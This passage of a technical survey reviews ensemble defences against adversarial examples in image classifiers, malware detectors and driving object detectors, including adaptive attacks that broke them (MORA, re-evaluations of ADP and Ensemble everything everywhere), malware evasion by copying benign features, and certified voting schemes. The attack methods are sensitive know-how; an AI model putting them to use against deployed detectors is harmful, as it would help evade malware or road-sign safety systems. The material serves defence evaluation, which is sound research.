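One suggested explanation for why combining the detectors helps so little is transfer, meaning that images crafted against one detector also fool the others. This is convincing for Feinman's detector, which stops fewer than one in ten of the images crafted against either of the others. Transfer between the other two is weaker. An image crafted against Metzen's detector gets past all three between 43% and 51% of the time. An attacker who relied on transfer would therefore fail about half the time, and would have to search for images that fool all three detectors together to succeed in those cases.

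The paper's subtitle, that ensembles of weak defences are not strong, is a fair summary for an operator, because attackers who knew the defence could defeat it. But combining defences did add some protection, raising the distortion in three of the four comparisons by factors between 1.2 and 1.8. The linear calculation gives roughly the same range for three members that weigh the input differently.

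The value of such a gain depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.601 has the same length as a change of about 1% to every pixel value, which nobody would see. On MNIST, 4.76 corresponds to changing every pixel by 17% of the range from black to white. He and colleagues call that very small, but a person would probably notice it. The experiments also don't show what happens when the members are robust to begin with, because none of these were.

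### The case for many weak members

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, accept that attackers can easily get round a small set of weak defences, and argue for a large, varied set. Each member transforms the image in its own way, for instance by rotating, shifting, compressing or denoising it, then classifies the result with a model trained on images transformed the same way. They built 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and combined their outputs by voting or averaging.

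They reason that an attack tunes its perturbation to exact pixel values and positions. Each transformation disturbs that tuning differently, so when one fails to remove the perturbation, another may succeed. In one test, they drew ensembles at random and attacked them with inputs crafted by Carlini and Wagner's method against the undefended model. As the ensembles grew from 2 members to 14, the highest error rate among five draws fell from 50% to 26%.

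They tested the defence against attackers with increasing knowledge. These are some of the results on CIFAR-100:

| What the attacker knows | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the undefended model | Existing attacks on that model | For one attack, 35% errors, against 50% for an adversarially trained network |
| The ensemble's answers to up to 5,000 images | Craft inputs on a substitute and transfer them | At a medium budget, 60% of inputs transfer, against 72% without the defence |
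| The predicted class, for up to 5,000 queries | Search for the nearest adversarial image | Perturbations 1.4 to 16 times as long as without the defence |
| Everything | Fool the members one after another | 7% success at the tightest limit on distortion, 72% at the loosest |

The defence does well in the first three rows, where the attacker is limited in some way. In the last row, the attacker has full knowledge but uses it poorly, because it never optimises against all the members together. It picks one member, adds a perturbation from a single gradient step against that member, checks which members are now wrong, and repeats until enough of them are. Even so, at the loosest limit, its inputs fooled 18 of the 22 members on average.

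Meng and colleagues reply that this successful attack is slow and easy to detect. Each input took 34 seconds to craft, 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended model, but few attackers would mind waiting 34 seconds. The perturbations were also large, with a vector length about 22% of the image's, and on MNIST a separate detector caught 89.8% of the adversarial images. But this detector was adapted from Feinman's, which He and colleagues had evaded in 2017, and the attacker in this test did not try to evade detection.

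In another test, the attacker averaged gradients over all the ensemble members he knew. His attacks succeeded more often when he knew more members, and they didn't need larger perturbations. There is therefore good evidence that large, varied ensembles help against attackers who know little about the design, but only weak evidence that they help against attackers who know all of it.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

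A later defence seemed to do much better. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined predictions in three ways within one image classifier:

1. They shrink each image to widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, add random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, and scale the copies back up. The network receives all four copies stacked together as a single input.
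2. They attach a small linear classifier to each of the network's inner layers, so that every layer makes its own prediction.
3. They combine these predictions with a rule called *CrossMax*, which stops any single prediction from dominating.

The second idea comes from an experiment in which a picture was changed so that the network's final output was wrong. Most of the inner layers still recognised the original object. Attacks on early layers also had little effect on middle and late ones.

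Suppose three predictors give an image of a dog these scores for "dog" and "cat": (4, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 50). The attacker has targeted only the third. A plain average gives 2.3 for dog and 16.7 for cat, so the attack succeeds. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of its scores, which leaves (0, −4), (0, −3) and (−50, 0). It then subtracts from each class the highest remaining score for that class, which is zero for both classes here. Finally, it takes the median for each class, or the third-highest value when it combines layers. The median is 0 for dog and −3 for cat, so CrossMax still classifies the image as a dog.

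Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the system with AutoAttack, allowing it to change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Three such networks combined kept 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The best published result on CIFAR-100 was 43%. With some adversarial training, accuracy rose to 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so chance could shift those figures by several points.

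Two further observations seemed to support the result. The researchers concluded from the behaviour of its variants that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients. When they optimised an image against the model, the changes looked like features of the target class, as often happens with robust models. The experiment on layers was less reassuring than it looked, because each attack targeted only one layer, and an attacker who faces the whole ensemble can target all the layers together.

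Zhang and colleagues did so, in the re-evaluation that brought CIFAR-10 accuracy down to 10.9%. They started from PGD and added one adjustment at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + gradients from a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
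| + averaging over the random noise (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second tailored attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack missed most of these adversarial inputs because the defence masks its gradients. The random noise makes the loss spiky, and CrossMax adds to the problem because the predictor that supplies the third-highest score changes with the input. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this switching as an advantage because the attacker has to keep changing targets. It hinders an attack that follows the gradient of CrossMax, but not one that follows the gradient of the average. They used AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, but that version could not replace CrossMax with a smoother function.

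Two existing checks would have exposed the problem. The first is to plot the loss around an image, which shows the spikes. The second is to test the attack on an altered model, whose last layer the evaluator has retrained so that every input is certain to have an adversarial input nearby. A sound attack should find nearly all of these adversarial inputs, but the original attack found 60%. Zhang and colleagues also point out that recognisable images from an attack are weak evidence that a model is robust. Attacks on robust models often produce them, but so did attacks on this model, which was barely robust.

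In the first version of the evaluators' report, each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The perturbations could therefore grow with every stage and reached ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial inputs to disk and checking them with a separate program that is given only the original images and the defence.

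The researchers trained their models with the defence's released code. The larger combinations behind the 72% and 78% figures were not public, so nobody could attack them directly. They use the same noise and CrossMax rule, which is reason enough to doubt the figures until someone attacks these combinations in the same way.

None of the steps in this attack was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known techniques thoroughly, and that anyone who proposes a defence should attack it this way before claiming it is robust.

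### Choosing a member at random

A defender can draw one member at random for each input instead of combining the members' answers. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two members but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. An attacker who knows which member will decide always succeeds, but one facing a random draw succeeds only half the time. If one perturbation fools both members, the attack succeeds whichever member is drawn.

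Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, use game theory to make the general case. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses how to move each input within the budget. The model includes a small penalty for moving an input, so the attacker moves only inputs that can be pushed across the decision boundary. The attacker's best reply to a fixed classifier is to push the inputs near the boundary across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip those inputs left, but this moves the boundary and gives the attacker new inputs to push, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case.

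They then built such a mixture for CIFAR-10. Under an adaptive PGD attack it kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

Adaptive PGD may not be strong enough to test a random mixture, because it follows the average of the members' gradients. If two members have equal and opposite gradients, the average is zero and the attack makes no progress, even though a step in either direction might fool one of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, designed an attack called ARC to avoid this. It works on the members one at a time and keeps a change only if the ensemble's expected error goes up. Under this attack, randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than single networks with ordinary adversarial training. The 55% figure therefore needs to be checked with a stronger attack.

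*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia et al., 2023) proves that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic one is at least as robust. To see why, suppose a malware filter picks one ensemble member at random to judge each file, and the best an attacker can do with a malicious file is to reduce the share of members that flag it to q. The random draw then misses the file with probability 1 − q. A fixed rule that blocks a file if more than a share u of the members flag it misses this file whenever u is at least q, which is true for a fraction 1 − q of the values of u from 0 to 1. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed rules therefore miss the file exactly as often as the random draw does. The same holds for false alarms on harmless files, so at least one threshold makes no more errors overall than the random draw.

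This is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues. They find a mixture that beats a given deterministic classifier, whereas the threshold rule gives a different deterministic classifier that matches a given mixture. In practice, the choice depends partly on computation, since the threshold rule runs every member on every file and the random draw runs only one.

Drawing one member at random has another weakness when the attacker can resubmit the same file, because each submission is a new draw, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. If an altered file gets past half of the members, the chance that at least one of ten submissions gets through is 99.9%.

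*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) also chooses models at random, in this case to detect malware. It starts with a pool of models of different types, some of them adversarially trained. It scores each model on accuracy, missed attacks and false alarms at several threat levels, then selects either the best models overall or the best of each type. To set the probability of drawing each model, it can solve a game between attacker and defender, rank the models by score, or give them all an equal chance.

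The main attackers in the StratDef tests had the training data but did not know which models the defence used. On DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps, the best version of StratDef classified 52.6% of inputs correctly against the strongest attacker when all inputs were adversarial. A majority vote of the same models reached at most 30%. Most of this advantage seems to come from choosing the good models more often. Giving every model an equal chance of being chosen produced the worst results of the three methods, and the game-based method sometimes gave one model a probability of 1, which removes the randomness. Some adversarially trained models reached 50% or more on their own.

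A year later, Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested StratDef and three similar defences with stronger attacks. The attacker, who saw only the verdicts, submitted up to about 1,500 files, trained four substitute models of different types on the verdicts, and used only adversarial inputs that fooled at least three of the four. Against the weakest defences, more than 96% of these inputs succeeded on both Android datasets. StratDef resisted the attacks best overall, and fewer than 1% of the inputs evaded it on the newer Android dataset.

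It did much worse on the same dataset against a simpler attack, which copies features from harmless apps into a malicious one and queries the defence until the app passes. This attack evaded the tested defences 90% of the time on average. On DREBIN, StratDef and the any-alarm rule were the hardest to evade, with the attack succeeding about 20% of the time against each. However, in the earlier study that rule had wrongly flagged up to 25% of harmless apps. Both studies altered lists of features instead of working apps, so real attackers might find some of these changes harder to make.

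Rashid and Such also submitted each successful input 100 times to measure how often the random draw would stop it on a repeat attempt. On DREBIN, inputs that evaded StratDef did so in 95 of 100 attempts on average, so the draw offered almost no protection. The average was 65 on the newer Android dataset and 53 on Windows programs. Against the other three defences, a successful input worked every time.

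## Training the members to fail differently

The ensembles described so far mostly get their diversity from design choices, such as a different image transformation for each member. A developer can instead train for diversity by adding a loss term that rewards members for differing. Several research groups tried this between 2019 and 2021, partly because they hoped to gain robustness without the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes. Attackers with full access to the models later eliminated most of the gains. Adversarial training of a whole ensemble has remained more robust, though it is less clear that an ensemble is the best use of the extra computation.

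### Rewards for disagreement

A classifier usually learns by minimising the *cross-entropy* CE(f(x), y), which is small when the model f gives the true class y a high probability. Diversity methods add a second term to this loss and differ mainly in what they compare between members.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, compare the members' second choices. Their method, *adaptive diversity promoting* (ADP), minimises

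Σᵢ CE(fᵢ(x), y) − α·H(f̄(x)) − β·log V².

Here f̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, and H is its entropy, which is high when the average spreads over many classes. To compute V, the developer removes the true class from each member's probabilities, scales each remaining vector to length 1, and takes the volume the vectors span, which is largest when they are at right angles to each other.

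Suppose three members all recognise a dog. One may divide its leftover probability among cat, deer and horse, another among frog, bird and ship, and the last among plane, car and truck. An attacker who wants all three to answer "cat" then starts with only one member that gives "cat" a share of its leftover probability. Five members cannot divide nine wrong classes equally, but Pang and colleagues found that ADP still clearly beat ordinary training with five members.

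Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) compare gradients instead of outputs. Their *gradient alignment loss* (GAL) is

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ(x), y) + λ·log Σᵢ﹤ⱼ exp(cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)),

where gᵢ is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the input. The added term grows as the gradients of any two members line up. They had in mind an attacker without access to the ensemble, who has to rely on transfer.

TRS adds smoothness, because its theorems show that differing gradients mean little when decision boundaries bend sharply. In outline, its loss is

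Σᵢ CE(fᵢ(x), y) + a·Σᵢ﹤ⱼ |cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)| + b·(greatest gradient length near x).

DVERGE (2020) trains each member on the others' weaknesses. Its target is *non-robust features*, patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. For member i, the loss is

Σⱼ≠ᵢ CE(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y),

where x′ⱼ is an image altered to mislead member j. To classify it correctly, member i has to rely on something other than the patterns that misled member j. Like GAL, DVERGE is mainly a defence against transferred inputs.

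### What stronger attacks found

Pang and colleagues reported that their strongest ADP ensemble kept 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is about a third of the usual budget, which is 8 on the 0–255 scale. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) noticed two odd results in the evaluation. At ε = 0.02, ADP kept 30.4% accuracy, while a leading adversarially trained model kept 27.8%. PGD also tended to be less effective than an almost identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point.

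Both oddities suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. They took ten steps of length ε/10, so an attack that starts from the original image can only just reach the edge of the budget, and one that starts from a random point may never reach the opposite side. Tramèr and colleagues took the released model and changed the attack a little at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As first published | 48% |
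| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that survived | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

The different attack starts with a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. None of these changes used ADP's loss. Pang and colleagues had listed several attacks in their evaluation, but three were close variants of one another, so they failed for the same reason.

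Tramèr and colleagues broke two more ensembles in the same study. In one, by Verma and Swami, each member answers a different yes-or-no question, such as whether an image belongs to a particular half of the classes. The system compares the string of answers with a codeword for each class and picks the closest match, so a few wrong answers should not matter. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. The code passed the members' outputs through a chain of functions that lost numerical precision and ruined the gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues removed part of that chain and made several attempts per image, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 5%.

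The other ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the average. The average is a poor match for a vote, since fooling two members is enough, but the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%.

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) identifies two reasons why standard attacks overestimate the robustness of such ensembles. Most of them average the members' probabilities, and when a member is very confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the input. Training for diversity also makes the members' gradients point in different directions, so they partly cancel when the attack adds them.

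Their attack, MORA, gives each member a weight that depends on how easily it can move the ensemble's decision. Let s_y be the probability that a member gives the true class, s_w the probability that it gives the leading wrong class, and M the number of members. The weight is

s_w·(1 + s_y − s_w)/M,

or zero if the member is already fooled. This is the rate at which the ensemble's lead for the true class shrinks as the member's raw score for the wrong class rises. A member with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 240 times the weight of one with 0.999 and 0.001. The attack recomputes the weights at every step, applies them to the raw scores instead of the probabilities, and mixes the result with the ensemble's own output.

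The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01 when the ensembles average probabilities. All the attacks have full access. Yu and colleagues had to retrain the TRS models because the originals were unavailable.

| Method | Members | No attack | Reported under attack | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9% | 29.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
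| GAL | 3 | 89.4% | 19.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GAL | 8 | 92.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0% | 47.4% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS | 3 | 70.0% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| TRS | 8 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

DVERGE with eight members is the only ensemble here that comes close to its reported figure. It also improves a great deal with extra members, which is consistent with its members having different weaknesses. But the perturbation budget is small, and Yu and colleagues found that most of the ensembles they tested fell to 0% accuracy or close to it at ε = 0.02. TRS's smoothness lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by about twenty points.

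AutoAttack itself overestimated the robustness of some of these ensembles by around ten points. It is much more reliable on the best defences against small perturbations. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks against top-ranked CIFAR-10 models and lowered their accuracy by less than one point compared with AutoAttack. A developer who evaluates a new ensemble with AutoAttack alone therefore cannot expect an equally reliable result.

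MORA could succeed against an eight-member ensemble after fooling only two members when the ensemble averaged raw scores, and three when it averaged probabilities, but it had to fool at least half when the members voted. Voting was still the weakest of the three combining rules, and averaging raw scores the strongest, for every ensemble that kept more than 2% accuracy. The number of members an attacker must fool is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to fool them. With eight DVERGE members, accuracy was 46.1% for a vote, 55.6% for averaged probabilities and 60.5% for averaged raw scores.

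These results concern attackers with full access. The argument for diversity training is stronger against attackers who craft inputs on a substitute model. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that such attacks should fail if ADP reduces the transfer of adversarial inputs between networks.

### One large network or several small ones

Running an ensemble of two networks takes about twice as much computation as running one, so a fair comparison gives the single network the same resources. Few studies do this. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) is an early exception. It reports experiments on CIFAR-10 with networks trained alone and in pairs, with and without adversarial training, and includes a single wider network with roughly as many parameters as a pair.

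They trained one of the pairs jointly. At each step, they crafted adversarial inputs against the average of the two members, then updated both members to reduce the loss of that average. For another pair, they trained each network adversarially on its own and then combined the two. The transferred inputs in the table fooled two other, normally trained networks every time. The last column shows PGD with 500 steps and full access. Both attacks had a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

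| Model | No attack | Transferred inputs | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, normal training | 95% | 26% | 4% |
| Two networks, normal training | 95% | 22% | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 84% | 81% | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarial training | 85% | 84% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarial training apart | not given | not given | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarial training jointly | 87% | 85% | 52% |

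Combining two normally trained networks did not help against either attacker. Adversarial training produced nearly all the robustness, and training a single network this way produced almost all the gain against transferred inputs. With roughly equal parameter counts, the jointly trained pair beat the wider network by five points against the attacker with full access and by one point on transferred inputs. The separately trained pair did no better than the wider network, so the advantage came from joint training and not from averaging.

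Joint training seems to make members specialise. Grefenstette and colleagues also trained four networks jointly and attacked each one separately. The networks' individual accuracy ranged from 49% to 79% on unaltered images, and their robust accuracy from 24% to 44%. Together they reached 88% and 50%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest one explanation, which they did not test: each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, and so has more influence on the average when it is right. If so, this might also help explain why voting did badly against MORA, since a vote ignores confidence.

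Four members were hardly more robust than two under a 20-step attack, although they had twice the parameters. The pair's five-point advantage was also measured before the MORA attack existed. Yu and colleagues found that MORA reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles that average probabilities by one to two points more than PGD did. A drop of that size would leave some of the pair's advantage, but the actual drop is unknown until someone tests the 2018 models with MORA.

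The same tests of DVERGE suggest that more members are not always better. With adversarial training and a budget of 0.03, accuracy under MORA was 42.7% for three members, 40.8% for five and 39.4% for eight. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.8% to 86.7% across the same ensembles, so adding members may have improved ordinary accuracy while reducing robustness.

Later methods also start from an attack on the whole ensemble. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) looks for the ensemble that achieves

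max over ensembles of min over x, δ and y′ of [f̄_y(x + δ) − f̄_y′(x + δ)],

where δ is a perturbation within the budget and y′ is any wrong class. The quantity in brackets is the ensemble's lead for the true class, so the method improves the lead where it is smallest. It builds the ensemble in stages, and each new member concentrates on the cases that the existing ones handle worst. iGAT, which Deng and Mu proposed in 2023, crafts adversarial inputs against the whole ensemble and distributes them among the members, instead of giving every member the same ones. It also adds a penalty for the members' most serious errors. Both methods have the attacker with full access in view.

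*Collaborative ensemble adversarial training* (CEAT), by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, concentrates on images where the other members disagree. If members b and c give an image different answers, member a's answer may settle the matter. When training member a, CEAT therefore adds the term

μ·exp(μ·|h_b − h_c|)·|f_a(x′) − f_a(x)|²,

where x′ is the adversarial version of image x, and h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two members give its true class. The squared difference penalises member a for changing its answer under attack, and the exponential increases that penalty where the others disagree. A similar term encourages correct answers on unaltered images.

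On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, an ensemble of three small networks trained with CEAT kept 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarially trained versions of ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE kept between 34.7% and 44.3%. Adding a fourth member to the CEAT ensemble, or giving its three members different architectures, raised its accuracy to about 53%.

The ablation, in which Li and colleagues removed parts of the method, shows where the robustness comes from:

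| Training | No attack | PGD with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs crafted against the ensemble, no added terms | 85.5% | 56.4% |
| + penalty for changing the answer | 83.1% | 59.7% |
| + more weight where the others disagree | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| + term for unaltered images (full CEAT) | 85.7% | 59.3% |

Weighting by disagreement, the new idea, adds less than one point of robust accuracy. The version with no added terms, whose members simply learn from attacks on the whole ensemble, already beats all four older diversity methods. Those methods explicitly reward members for differing, and their best result under the same attack was 48.7%. This evidence is limited because the ablation used only PGD and a close relative of it, and full CEAT lost another 7.5 points under AutoAttack.

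Li and colleagues compared CEAT only with other ensembles, so their results do not show whether one larger network would have done as well. The best evidence on that question is still the modest advantage that Grefenstette and colleagues found in 2018.

*CARE* (2024) reports a similar contrast for security applications such as malware detection. An adaptive attack easily defeated a simple ensemble, but an ensemble with adversarial training and optimised weights for its members resisted the attacks in the study.

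### New members for every video frame

An attacker can print a patterned patch and stick it to a road sign so that a driving system no longer detects the sign in its video stream. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an ensemble defence of the same name against such patches on recorded images, on a real road and in a driving simulator.

AdROD uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the weights of another network. For every frame, it turns fresh random numbers into ten different versions of a standard object detector. Because these detectors are replaced at each frame, they don't give the attacker a fixed target, as ten stored detectors would. The same random numbers determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block before a detector sees the image. Each detector learns to recognise objects in its own shuffled version of the image, but the shuffling also scrambles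 the patch.

The training loss penalises correlation between the detectors' weights. Wu and colleagues call this *weight diversity*, and call the combination of shuffling and matching detectors *functional diversity*. They measured how much each contributed on stop signs. Accuracy on ordinary images is measured by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false detections.

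| Version | Patch succeeds | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Ordinary detector with shuffled pixels | 83.4% | 0.132 |
| Weight diversity only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Functional diversity only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

Neither kind of diversity gives much protection alone, but the two together give far more. Combining them lowers accuracy, however, because the system in this test accepted every object that any detector reported, including false ones. To recover accuracy, AdROD accepts confident detections, plus a few doubtful ones on which the detectors disagree most. Disagreement suggests that an object is real, because a patch seldom hides a real sign from all ten detectors, whereas the detectors tend to agree on false detections. Accuracy returns to 0.541 after AdROD also merges in the ordinary detector's results.

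Wu and colleagues tried ensembles of 2 to 30 detectors. The patch succeeded less often as the number grew, but going beyond ten brought little further improvement. Computation grew almost in proportion to the number of detectors. With ten, AdROD takes 13 times as long as the ordinary detector, and on a computer built for vehicles it processes 5.4 frames a second instead of about 67.

The attacker in the ablation had crafted the patch against the ordinary detector, so those figures measure resistance to transferred attacks. Wu and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew everything except the random numbers for each frame. These attackers generated their own sample of detectors and optimised the patch against that sample and the ordinary detector together. Their best patch succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the transferred one. When they added a term to make the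 detectors agree, so that AdROD would not notice the hidden sign, they succeeded less often.

These attacks were adaptive, but they may not have been strong. With two sampled detectors, the patch still hid the sign from the ordinary detector about 62% of the time. With ten, that fell to between 22% and 33%, even though the ordinary detector has no defence. Wu and colleagues conclude that diversity makes the optimisation harder. Their figures would also fit a search that missed effective patches, as happened in the first tests of ADP and of *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Running the attack for more steps, or changing the weights during it as in MORA, would help to distinguish these explanations.

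The comparison with adversarial training shows what the extra computation buys. Wu and colleagues trained a single detector on stop signs with patches, which adds nothing to its running time. The table gives the success rates of patches crafted against the ordinary detector:

| Target | Ordinary detector | Single detector trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
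| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

The single detector did as well as AdROD on the attack it was trained for, using a thirteenth of the computation. AdROD did better on objects and patches that the developer did not anticipate. A single detector trained on patches for many kinds of object would be a stronger comparison, but Wu and colleagues tested only detectors trained on patches for one kind.

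On the road, results depended on the camera. In tests with a printed patch and the researchers' own camera, AdROD missed the stop sign in 2.5% of frames on average. In a separate security challenge, a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller, and one patch succeeded in 31.0% of frames, down from 75.9% without the defence. But a car does not need to detect the sign in every frame. In the simulator, a car running AdROD continuously never missed the stop at speeds between 20 and 40 km/h.

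Wu and colleagues also built a faster mode, which runs the ordinary detector and adds the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames. Without an attack, this adds 3% to the running time. In this mode, the car occasionally missed the stop at 40 km/h because the system had less time to detect that the sign had disappeared. If a patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, the system never tracks the sign, so the ensemble never starts.

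## Votes with a proof, and members that see different data

In the ensembles described so far, every member sees the whole input, so one perturbation can reach all of them. A developer can instead show each member only part of the input. An attack that reaches only a few parts can then change only a few votes, so the ensemble's decision is provably safe if the majority is large enough. The proof holds whatever search method the attacker uses, so it covers adaptive attackers. It no longer applies if the attacker can change more of the input than the developer assumed.

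### The counting rule

Suppose the winning class has a votes and the runner-up has b, and an attack can reach at most Δ members. In the worst case, all Δ of them had voted for the winner and now vote for the runner-up. The winner is left with a − Δ votes and the runner-up has b + Δ, so the lead is now

a − b − 2Δ.

If the original lead was more than 2Δ, the decision cannot change. Unlike a calculation that multiplies miss rates, this rule does not assume that members fail independently.

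Take a program file of 2,000,000 bytes, cut into 20 windows of 100,000 bytes each. A classifier judges every window separately, and 13 windows vote "malicious" and 7 "harmless":

| Windows the attack touches | Worst possible vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 to 7 | malicious |
| 2 | 11 to 9 | malicious |
| 3 | 10 to 10 | depends on the rule for ties |
| 4 | 9 to 11 | harmless |

A continuous stretch of p changed bytes touches at most ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 windows of w bytes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the extra window covers a stretch that crosses a boundary. An attacker who rewrites 100,000 bytes in a row therefore changes at most two windows, and the file keeps its "malicious" label.

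The same attacker can void the guarantee by changing one byte in each of four windows, because the rule assumes that any change to a window, however small, can flip its vote. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) handle an attack in several places by adding up the values of Δ for the separate stretches. Ten stretches of 10,000 bytes change as many bytes as one stretch of 100,000, but they can touch all 20 windows.

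The rule also applies to an incoming file that may already have been attacked. If its lead is more than 2Δ, no attack within the limit can have changed the decision. The decision may still be wrong, because the classifier could have misjudged the original file too.

### Patches on images

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, applied the rule to images. The attacker may put anything inside one square patch, anywhere in the image. The defence keeps one vertical band of pixels, blanks out the rest and classifies what is left. It repeats this for every position of the band and counts the votes.

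A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 bands of width s. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 band positions, counting those that wrap around the edge. With bands 4 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch overlaps 8 of them, so the correct class needs a lead of more than 16 votes.

Earlier researchers kept randomly chosen pixels instead of a connected region, which gives a patch more chances to interfere. In an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2-by-2 block. There are also few enough blocks or bands to classify them all, so the votes are exact counts instead of estimates from a random sample. This is why the method is called *derandomised smoothing*.

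Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5-by-5 patches, with 83.8% accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, certified accuracy was only 13.9% for a 42-by-42 patch, and accuracy on unaltered images was 44.6%. A narrow band often shows too little of an object to identify it among so many classes. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), later researchers improved both the certificates and the running time by using vision transformers, a newer type of network.

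Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, took the opposite approach and hid a small part of the image while keeping the rest. Their masks are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32-by-32 patch on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. The defence works in two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
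2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these two-mask answers agree with the dissenting answer, output it.
3. If no dissenting answer passes this test, output the majority answer.

The proof requires the classifier to recognise the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks. The defence could then go wrong in only three ways, one for each step:

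- All the first-round answers could agree on the wrong class. But one mask covers the patch, and its answer is right.
- A wrong dissenting answer could pass the second round. But one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right answer, which breaks the agreement.
- The defence could fall back on a wrong majority. But then the mask that covers the patch is a dissenter, and all its two-mask answers are right, so the defence has already output the correct class.

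The attacker can therefore win the first-round vote by 35 to 1 and still fail.

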